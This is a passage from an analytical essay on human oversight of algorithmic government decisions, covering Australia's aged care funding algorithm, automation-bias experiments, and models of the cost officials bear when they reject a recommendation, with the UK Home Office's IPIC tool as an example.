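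Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, the people who wrote the rules could have the control that the delegate lacks, but only if they understand what the rules do. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, doubted that they did. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his finding that the department had failed to understand important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them.

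### The government's reasons and the reviews so far

Pugh told the inquiry that the old system was not working. People with similar clinical needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, officials approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, then the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also cited A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

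The difference in top-level approvals is the stronger of these arguments. Pugh's figures do not separate out real differences in need, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that assessors applied different standards. A fixed formula removes that source of inequality if different assessors would enter the same answers for the same person, but the standard it applies to everyone may still be wrong.

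The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people also leave funds unspent when they cannot find a provider. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the government itself underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which Aged Care Minister Sam Rae attributed to providers' limited capacity.

An older person who disagrees with a level has 28 days after receiving the notice to ask the department for a review. The inquiry heard early figures for reviews under the new law, and Liao gives later ones.

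| | At the Senate inquiry | By early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since 1 November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Reviews finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decisions changed | 24 | 132 |
| Changed, as a share of finalised | 13% | 22% |

The 22% understates how often people won once a reviewer considered the merits. Of the 606 finalised requests, people withdrew 215, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59% of these 224. However, the outcomes Liao lists add up to only 541, and the other 65 could change that percentage.

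These figures do not give an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and some requests may concern decisions other than the funding level. The figures also do not show whether reviewers changed a level by correcting the answers, which delegates can already do, or for some other reason. On the other hand, a person who cannot see how the answers produced the level may not know there is anything to challenge.

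There were 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the old system. The 989 requests arrived in about seven months, roughly ten times the earlier monthly rate. Publicity and the arrival of a new programme may account for part of the increase, but its size gave critics a strong reason to ask for the override to be restored.

### Attempts to restore an override in 2026

Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament on 9 February whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". In March, Rae still said the tool was doing a good job. Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter calling for human oversight, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation.

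The government made its first concession on 3 June, when it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease but left the override rule in place. An escalation pathway followed, giving officials another chance to revisit the answers in complex cases where the level does not seem to match the person's needs. As Liao describes it, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm (f in the formula) still determines the funding.

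Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors depart from the algorithm when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. According to The Weekly Source (2026), documents supporting the bill describe a tool that works "in a supporting capacity only". The bill would also require decision notices to explain how officials had used the tool, and give a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had made a mistake.

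The bill had passed the Senate by the beginning of July but still needed approval from the House of Representatives. Wallace's *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* lists the Greens, One Nation and Pocock among its supporters and Labor as opposed. Wallace is a Coalition politician arguing for his side's bill, but *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) also reports that it passed despite Labor's votes against it.

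Rae promised his own mechanism, which Aged Care Insite describes as a legislated route for referring an assessment to the System Governor, a statutory office in the aged care system. The Governor could change the result in "extenuating circumstances". Unlike the earlier escalation pathway, this would let someone change the level itself. But that person would be in Canberra, and the assessor who had met the older person could only refer the case.

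Aged Care Insite also quotes an objection that the override bill "would actually risk undermining fairness and, importantly, slowing access". The fairness concern has some force, since letting assessors depart from the algorithm could bring back the old regional differences. The concern about speed is a less convincing reason to prefer escalation, because an assessor overrides a level while the case is already open, whereas a referral puts the case in a second queue. Delay matters because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days, according to the audit office.

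The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman welcomed the publication but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A departmental official had written a year earlier that it was not a black box, because experts would be able to examine it. Both descriptions can be true if the formula is simple but the public cannot see its details.

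The Ombudsman found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and rejected much of the department's evidence of testing. The department had cited the 2023 trials and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

According to EconoTimes, his investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report is therefore strong evidence about how the department built and ran the system, but much weaker evidence about how many people received the wrong level. Orange City Life writes that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, which could leave the impression that he had also measured the algorithm's mistakes.

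The Ombudsman made ten recommendations, including a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation but did not accept it, and pointed to its escalation process for complex cases. UA.News reports that the Ombudsman doubted that referring cases to the department would be enough.

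A Senate committee reached a similar conclusion. MinterEllison's *New aged care reforms three months in review* (2026) lists 24 November as the due date for the committee's report on Support at Home. According to Head Topics, the committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms that set funding and priority. The priority algorithm matters a great deal to people in the queue. On 30 June, more than 106,000 people were still waiting for the level of help that officials had approved.

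The committee was still asking for the change, which indicates that Ruston's bill had not restored the override by then. The government expects the review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, so delegates remained bound by the algorithm's level at the end of 2026. The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

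### Disability budgets on the same model

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, has been preparing to use computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's support needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Under the planned design, a delegate may accept the assessment or order a new one, but may not change the calculated budget.

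Instead of confirming an assessment, the delegate can order a new one, but this can correct only the assessor's errors, not flaws in the formula. For example, an assessment might lead to a budget of A$60,000 when the participant's support costs A$75,000. If the assessor overlooked a need, a second assessment may reveal it and raise the budget. If the assessor recorded everything correctly but the formula undervalues a need, an equally careful second assessment will produce A$60,000 again. A third would give the same result, and the participant would go without the missing support in the meantime.

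The normal remedy would be an appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions independently. Under the planned limits, however, the tribunal, much like the delegate, could not set a different budget. It could send a case back for another assessment, but that assessment would go through the same formula. A participant could prove that A$60,000 was too little and still not obtain an order for more.

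Parliament passed a wider set of changes to the scheme on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed the bill the next day (NDIS, 2026). SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the bill largely kept cuts from the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years.

The new law did not immediately switch the scheme to computer-generated budgets. In late August, the NDIS listed only two changes as already in effect. One lets the minister set maximum prices for supports, and neither introduced a new way of calculating budgets or limited the tribunal. The NDIS told participants they could keep using their existing plans.

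Only participants, their nominees and child representatives may now ask for a reassessment before the scheduled date, and the agency has 90 days to decide whether to carry it out. The person must show a significant and ongoing change in their abilities and support needs, or in their living, education, work or informal support arrangements. This route can help someone whose needs have grown since the last plan, but not someone whose budget was too low from the start and whose circumstances have not changed.

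## Automation bias and the order in which officials see the output

Delegates in Australia's aged care system are not allowed to change the funding level the algorithm sets. Many officials elsewhere are allowed to reject an output, so their control depends on whether they notice when it is wrong and then act. Automation bias is the usual explanation when they don't.

Psychologists divide automation bias into two errors. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong output although other information contradicts it, and an omission error by missing a problem that the system failed to flag. In the hypothetical benefits office, an official makes a commission error by signing a proposal to stop a payment when payslips in the file show that the claimant reported her income correctly. The official makes an omission error by overlooking an obvious underpayment in an open file because no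 warning appeared on the screen. It would be misleading to call either mistake a bias if the official never received the file or had nothing to compare the output with, because the official would then lack the information needed to notice the mistake.

### Errors in a flight simulator

Much of the later research builds on an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). It compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for a study of this design.

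Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenter warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

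Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it mishandled. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it failed on about one event in five, although students might trust such an aid less. A benefits office could likewise make fewer mistakes overall after introducing a system, even as its officials began making mistakes they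 would not have made alone.

The students' setting was much simpler than a benefits office. They had ten seconds to react to a gauge but could check it with a glance. An official may have half an hour but must open the file and read it, so it is hard to say which of them would catch more errors.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several precautions. Having a second person watch the screen, telling students that they must check the aid, and adding the word "Verify" to its instructions made no measurable difference. When the experimenter explained the two kinds of error beforehand, students followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, against 3.84 after ordinary training) but missed just as many events that the aid did not announce. An office that adds a second signature to each decision should therefore not assume that this doubles the chance of catching a mistake.

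### Why people go along with a system

One explanation is that following the output saves effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions attributed to an AI system, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. However, the students in the flight simulator found the task as difficult with the aid as without it, and reported trying just as hard. People can evidently skip checks without feeling that their job has become easier, so it would be unfair to blame laziness.

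People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. Suppose a careful check takes 20 minutes and one output in 20 is wrong. An official who checks everything spends nearly seven hours for each error found, mostly confirming correct outputs. Relying on the system is then reasonable, but it becomes a bias when the official ignores signs that the present case is different. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which tools that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. Once the tools started giving wrong answers, that reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article does not give the size of these effects.

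Divided attention can produce the same errors in people who do not particularly trust the system. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of earlier studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that attention plays a central role. It found that both experts and beginners who have several tasks at once pay less attention to the one the system seems to be handling. The review also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which is compatible with the follow-up experiment, where an explanation reduced one kind of error but not the other. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure make overreliance worse, while being accountable to others for a decision reduces it.

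The remaining explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust it too little. An official who reads "undeclared income: A$500" may conclude from the payslips that the true figure is A$400, even though the payslips alone would have suggested A$200. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a model's score, so the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

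Unlike the other explanations, anchoring implies that the timing of the output on an official's screen matters. An office could weaken the anchor by showing the output after the official has made an estimate, since it could no longer serve as the starting point. This change would not address an excessive workload.

### The Dutch experiments and selective adherence

In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) used three experiments in the Netherlands to test the common claim that officials simply defer to computers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. If people gave a computer's prediction special authority, those who received the algorithm's prediction should have followed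 it more often than those who received the expert's.

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow a prediction of a teacher's performance when it came from an algorithm than when it came from an expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. The researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background in that experiment, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype they already hold.

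The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Again, participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's, but this time they did not show selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not confirm it without a similar group of civil servants tested before the scandal. Civil servants may always have differed from the earlier participants on this task, or the second experiment's result may have been a fluke.

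These findings are evidence against the idea that officials defer more to a computer's advice than to a human expert's, but they do not show that officials catch wrong outputs. If people follow a mistaken algorithm and a mistaken expert equally often, there is no difference between the groups, yet the teacher still gets an unfair evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also consider it too early to dismiss automation bias, since officials who use such systems every day may come to trust them more than survey participants do.

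Selective adherence, where it occurs, would be hard for an office to spot. Suppose the benefits system wrongly proposes to stop 100 payments, 50 of them to members of a stereotyped minority. Officials reject 10 of these 50 proposals and 30 of the 50 that concern other claimants. They have rejected 40% of the wrong proposals, which might reassure a supervisor that they are thinking for themselves. But they corrected the error for only 20% of the minority claimants, compared with 60% of the others.

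### Experiments with professionals

The choice of participants appears to affect the results a good deal. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all gave experts tasks that suited their work. Among the nine that found it, the studies with experts and realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of the bias. Five of the others recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where workers try to finish as many as possible.

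The survey suggests that participants in many of these studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. Officials have expertise and usually some concern for the outcome, so they may do better. But an official with a daily quota has the same reason to hurry as someone paid by the task.

The largest recent experiment with working professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the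 applicants they chose had done well.

Of the professionals, 460 chose without help. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 saw grades from a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

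The warning did not make the professionals who used the generic system more cautious, and they followed it as much as the others followed the fair one. When deciding on their own, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. Choices made with the generic system also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

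Yet the professionals often did not follow the AI. Even when its overall grade for one applicant was two points higher than for the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, reports that people were "just as likely" to follow either kind of system. A quick reader could miss that they followed both only weakly.

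The AI's grades had a weak influence, but it was enough to reverse the direction of discrimination between men and women. Someone checking one professional's 12 choices might see many disagreements with the AI and conclude that the person was in charge. The researchers saw the effect of the grades when they compared hundreds of people who had seen different ones. An official's willingness to reject some outputs is therefore weak evidence that the system has not influenced the rest.

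The professionals' own preferences also affected whom they chose, about as strongly with either AI system as without one. This suggests that they combined the grades with their own inclinations and did not use the AI as an excuse to discriminate more. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals and found that they saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A benefits official might feel much the same about a ministry's rules, but the experiment included no government officials.

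### Adjusting the output without improving it

Offering people some control can make them more willing to use an algorithm without improving their decisions. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students saw a short profile of each person and could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers picked human estimates almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

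When the students had to accept an estimate as it stood, they preferred the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimate afterwards, that share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate.

The students were less likely to adjust an estimate from the algorithm than a nearly identical one from a person. The Dutch experiments looked for this kind of difference and did not find it. Human review is supposed to be most useful when the system is badly wrong, but whichever source the students used, they were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they changed them by less.

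One likely reason is that the students had little information. A short profile does not show that an estimate is 40 places too high in the ranking, so a large error may look no stranger than a small one. An official who can check payslips and make phone calls can find out more. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance between greater use and lower accuracy to depend on the reviewer's expertise, the system's reliability and whether the reviewer can examine the information behind the recommendation. Their result is a good reason to doubt that giving reviewers the power to change decisions is enough to improve them.

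### Forming a view before seeing the output

Suppose an official reads a claimant's file, concludes that she reported her income correctly, and only then sees the system's proposal to stop her payment. The disagreement gives the official a reason to check the payslips again. If the official sees the proposal first, they may search the same payslips for undeclared income, and the disagreement may never arise.

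The order also determines what the office can learn from its own records. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) experiment, workers judged images before they saw an AI recommendation, so that researchers could tell whether a worker who agreed with the AI had been influenced by it or had reached the same answer independently. The benefits office whose officials signed all 10,000 proposals cannot tell this from their signatures. If the officials had recorded a provisional view of each case before seeing the system's proposal, a supervisor could see whether they had agreed with the system all along or had kept changing their minds to match it.

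Recording a view first does not fully protect it from the output. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks, received numerical advice and then submitted a final forecast. When they had advice from two AI sources, they kept roughly a third of the weight on their original judgement. If the advice is the same from both sources, this gives approximately

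final forecast = (1/3 × first forecast) + (2/3 × advice)

Someone who first forecast 120 applications and then received advice of 90 would revise the forecast to about 100. If 120 was correct, the advice introduced an error of 20, compared with 30 if the person had adopted it entirely. Everyone in this experiment made a forecast before receiving advice, so the experiment does not show how much closer to 90 they would have ended up if they had seen the advice first.

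*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* (2026) simulates decisions about welfare eligibility to compare showing reviewers an algorithm's recommendation before they make a provisional assessment with showing it afterwards. Four open-source language models, rather than people, acted as the reviewers and made 16,070 decisions over 12 runs. A mathematical model tracked how they divided their attention and how their trust in the algorithm changed.

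Showing reviewers the recommendation before they assessed a case reduced the share of errors they corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the language model. For example, if reviewers who assessed cases first corrected 60 of every 100 errors, those who saw the recommendation first would correct about 17 to 43.

In the simulation, reviewers also relied on the algorithm more in unusual cases when it was more accurate in routine ones, but only if they saw its recommendation first. This suggests that trust learned in routine cases might carry over to cases the system handles badly. For example, reviewers used to agreeing with a system that is excellent at assessing claimants with a monthly salary could also agree with its poor assessments of people who live on irregular payments from delivery apps. Reviewers' attention shifted between types of case during the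 simulation, but this did not reliably improve accuracy for applicants with irregular app-based income or missing documents.

All four models were affected in the same direction, so the result is not peculiar to one system. But language models can be sensitive to the order of text for reasons unrelated to how people think, and they don't get tired or worry about whether a claimant can pay the rent. The paper presents its results as "directional evidence" and a source of hypotheses for experiments with people. A business case should not cite the figures of 16.7 and 43.1 as the expected benefit of redesigning an office's screens.

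Assessing the case first also has drawbacks. It takes time that an official with 60 cases a day may not have, and it could make officials defend a mistaken first impression against a correct output. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would mostly have done better by following the AI, so deciding independently of a system does not guarantee a better decision. Measuring how often officials improve on the outputs they reject would require data from real offices.

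### From advice to committed outputs

Researchers have mostly tested automation bias on advice that people could reject before anyone acted on it. A student in the flight simulator could ignore the aid, and a bank employee could choose the other applicant before anyone received a loan. Some officials, however, review an output only after it has taken effect, such as when a payment has already stopped. The experiments provide some grounds for predicting what these officials will do, but none compared officials who reviewed an output before it took effect with officials who reviewed the same output afterward.

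Anchoring could well be stronger when an official handles a complaint about a stopped payment, because the official usually knows what the system decided before opening the file. Effort probably also favours keeping the decision, since leaving it alone takes no work and reversing it may mean correcting several records and arranging a repayment. The experiment with 2,784 people supports this prediction only indirectly, because it was about labelling data and nobody's income depended on the answer.

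Officials may also be more likely to overturn a decision after it takes effect, because a person whose payment has stopped may telephone and provide evidence that was not in the file. Officials in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework overturned more than a quarter of the Penalty Zone failures they investigated after the system had suspended payments. It is unknown whether they would have overturned more before the suspension, because no comparable group of officials investigated such failures before payments stopped.

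Automation bias cannot explain errors that no official reviewed, such as the wrong findings of fraud that Michigan's computer made by itself. It may have contributed to the wrong findings that involved staff, but the agency's figures don't show what those staff saw, or in what order.

For the same reason, an office can remove the bias and still leave its officials with little control. If a better order of work let the officials in the earlier illustration notice all 100 wrong proposals, and nothing else changed, they would still stop only 25 of the errors from reaching claimants.

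## What it costs an official to reject a recommendation

An official can see that a recommendation is wrong and still accept it. In the earlier illustration, the benefits officials noticed that 60 proposals were wrong but signed 30 of them. They may have done so because rejecting a proposal usually takes more work and carries more risk than accepting it. An official who accepts a wrong proposal can blame the system, but has no such excuse for rejecting a correct one.

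Rejecting a recommendation can take an official extra time, whether or not the rejection is correct. The official may have to write down reasons, wait for a supervisor's approval or sit through an audit of all rejections. The lost time matters more if the office counts finished cases, because an official who correctly rejects several recommendations may miss a daily target that a colleague meets by accepting every one.

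Other consequences follow only when a rejection proves wrong. The official may face blame, a disciplinary hearing or an audit, and perhaps be accused of endangering the whole scheme. A manager who hires someone against an algorithm's advice will find the decision harder to explain if the new employee performs badly. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

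A deviation cost is a burden that falls more heavily on rejecting a recommendation than on accepting it. Having to give reasons for both choices would slow officials down without favouring either, so it would not be a deviation cost. Some deviation costs are justified because a written explanation can expose favouritism and a supervisor may stop a careless rejection.

### How blame moves the threshold

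McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use a mathematical model to work out how the fear of blame changes decisions. One of their examples is a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. An algorithm recommends one or the other. The judge can make the mistake of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, or of releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. The model needs four quantities:

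- p is the chance, in the judge's estimate, that the defendant will do harm if released, where "harm" means a new crime or a missed court date.
- cI is the cost of detaining someone who would have done no harm.
- cII is the cost of releasing someone who does harm.
- Δ (delta) is the extra loss the judge suffers if the algorithm recommended detention, the judge released the defendant anyway, and the defendant did harm.

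Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × cII, and detaining the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cI. A judge with no recommendation to worry about therefore releases the defendant if

p ≤ cI / (cI + cII)

If both mistakes cost 1, the judge releases anyone whose chance of doing harm is at most 50%. When the algorithm recommends detention, a harmful release costs the judge cII + Δ, and the rule becomes

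p ≤ cI / (cI + cII + Δ)

With Δ = 3, the threshold for detention falls from 50% to 20%. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 30% chance of doing harm. If all were released, about 30 would do harm, and if all were detained, about 70 would be detained needlessly. A judge who minds both mistakes equally would release all 100, but one who also fears blame for going against the algorithm would detain them all.

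The recommendation may contain real information, which a sensible judge will take into account. But p already includes whatever the judge has learned from it, so Δ lowers the threshold for a reason unrelated to the defendant.

A recommendation to release could have the opposite effect if the judge expected criticism for detaining someone harmless. McLaughlin and Spiess think this pressure is often weaker, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Likewise, a doctor may face a lawsuit for missing a diagnosis but may only annoy an insurer by ordering an unnecessary test. A benefits official who rejects a proposal to stop a payment takes a risk similar to that of a judge who rejects a recommendation to detain. If the claimant turns out not to be entitled to the money, an auditor can trace the overpayment to that rejection.

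McLaughlin and Spiess also derive Δ from prospect theory, in which people compare results with a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the recommendation is the reference point, a mistake made by rejecting it feels like a loss the judge could have avoided by complying. When losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ equals cII, and with both mistakes costing 1, the threshold falls to 33%. Officials might therefore be reluctant to reject recommendations even in an office that never punished anyone for doing so.

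McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate the effect on decisions with a simplified case. The judge knows one number about the defendant and the algorithm uses another. Each number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant does harm if they add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention if its number is above 0.5. If a needless detention and a harmful release each count as a loss of 1, their formulas imply that a judge working alone decides 25% of cases wrongly. The recommendation cuts this to 12.5% if the judge has no fear of blame, and to 14.75% if Δ = 3 for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain. Fear of blame also changes which mistakes the judge makes. Among defendants the algorithm recommends detaining, needless detentions rise from about 3% of all cases to 8%, while harmful releases fall from about 3% to 0.5%.

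In this example, a judge who strongly fears blame still does better with a recommendation than without one. This is a fair argument for giving officials recommendations even where they feel unable to reject them freely. However, McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a judge may do worse with any recommendation than with none if Δ is very large and the algorithm has much less information than the judge.

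### Adding the paperwork

Fear of blame has no effect on an official who is certain that rejecting the recommendation is right. If p = 0, a release cannot be harmful, so the judge can safely reject the recommendation. But even an official who is certain has to do the paperwork.

McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed cost for every rejection as an alternative to Δ. The following extension, which is not in their paper, combines the two. Let k be the fixed cost of rejecting a recommendation to detain, measured on the same scale as the other costs. The judge then releases the defendant if

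p ≤ (cI − k) / (cI + cII + Δ)

If k = 0.4, the judge minds the paperwork 40% as much as detaining one harmless person. With cI = cII = 1, the threshold would be 30% with the paperwork alone, 20% with Δ = 3 alone, and 12% with both.

| Cost of rejecting | Highest chance of harm at which the judge releases |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Paperwork only (k = 0.4) | 30% |
| Blame only (Δ = 3) | 20% |
| Paperwork and blame | 12% |

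If k is greater than cI, the judge detains everyone the algorithm recommends detaining, including people the judge knows are harmless. An official in the benefits office might likewise have payslips that prove a claimant right and still sign the proposal to stop her payment, because writing the report and arguing with a supervisor seem worse than making the wrong decision. This happens more easily the less the official minds harming the claimant. An official who never meets claimants may mind less, and having to fill in a short form may then be enough to prevent a rejection.

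The numbers for k and Δ are invented, and an office could not easily measure either. The formula is more useful for predicting which reform would help. A promise not to punish honest mistakes lowers Δ, but officials still have to fill out the form. A shorter form lowers k, but an official who is unsure about the case may still fear the consequences of rejecting the recommendation.

### Why this is not automation bias

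Automation bias changes what an official believes about a case, while a deviation cost changes how the official acts on that belief. In the formulas, a judge with automation bias might put p at 60% when the evidence supports 30%, perhaps through anchoring or inattention. A judge facing a deviation cost can correctly estimate p at 30% and still detain the defendant, because that cost has lowered the threshold for detention to 20%.

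Failing to notice errors and being deterred from rejecting them are problems that need different remedies. If officials recorded a provisional view before seeing the output, they might notice more errors, but they would still have to write the same report and risk the same blame to reject one. Training officials to recognise wrong outputs has the same limitation. The report and the risk of blame could even weaken the effect of training, since an official who expects to sign anyway has less reason to check.

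Suppose an official first writes "continue the payment", sees the algorithm's proposal to stop it, and then signs the decision to stop it. The official may have changed their mind or may have decided that disagreeing was not worth the trouble, and the office would find it hard to tell which from its records. One way to find out would be to ask the official, after they have seen the proposal, for a confidential estimate of how likely it is to be right. An official who privately thinks the proposal is wrong but signs it is still forming their own judgement of the case.

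### Withholding uncertain recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess propose that an algorithm recommend release or detention only when its prediction is fairly certain, and otherwise make no recommendation and leave the decision to the judge. In the uncertain cases, the judge then has no recommendation to reject, and so doesn't have to fear extra blame or complete any paperwork that a rejection would require.

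In the example with the two numbers, the algorithm could recommend release if its number is at most one third, recommend detention if it is above two thirds, and otherwise mark the case as uncertain. With Δ = 3, the share of wrong decisions would fall from 14.75% to about 9.3%. Part of this gain arises because three possible messages give the judge more information than two. Even for a judge with no fear of blame, the share would fall from 12.5% to about 8.3%. But the improvement is larger for the judge who fears blame, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that the algorithm could improve decisions further by recommending detention a little less often.

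They also consider a judge who sees a full risk score, such as a 55% chance of harm. If the score were hidden in borderline cases, a judge who was indifferent to blame would decide worse because they had less information, but one who read 55% as an instruction to detain might decide better. Their model also suggests that an office that already shows officials the score should not add an explicit recommendation, because it would add no information and officials could be blamed for rejecting it.

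The proposal assumes that a mistake carries no extra blame when the algorithm has recommended nothing. This is plausible if the office tells officials that such cases are theirs to decide, but less so if a supervisor later asks why the official took a chance on a case that was difficult even for the algorithm. Borderline cases also take longer to decide without help, so if an office withholds recommendations but leaves its daily target unchanged, officials would face pressure to decide quickly instead of pressure to follow the recommendation.

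### The Home Office's immigration tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to sort people who may face immigration enforcement. The tool applies "business rules" to their records, recommends what action an official should consider next, and ranks the cases by priority. Privacy International, a London campaign group, spent a year trying to obtain documents about it under freedom-of-information law.

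Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials had to explain their decision if they rejected one of IPIC's recommendations, but not if they accepted it. They also had longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when accepting them is so much less work.

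The required explanation is a fixed burden of the kind that k represents, because officials must write it even when the rejection is plainly right. These explanations may help the Home Office find faults in its rules. But officials must justify leaving a person alone, while they can move someone a step closer to enforcement without giving a reason. The file may therefore not show why an official accepted a recommendation.

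The difference in time limits is weaker evidence of pressure. Officials have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, which favours acceptance overall. But being able to undo a rejection makes it less risky, so a cautious official might reject more readily.

Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, that the Home Office was withholding parts of the documents. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office replied that a member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". It said it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system before it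 is carried out.

That extra step matters because a deviation cost is the difference between the burden of rejecting a recommendation and the burden of accepting it. If entering an accepted action takes longer than explaining a rejection, an official in a hurry might prefer to reject. Timing both tasks would show which is quicker. The lack of a target for acceptances is less reassuring, since a target for the number of cases reviewed would be enough to put officials at a disadvantage when they make the slower choice. Encouraging staff to reject bad recommendations may reduce their fear of blame, but they still have to write the explanation.

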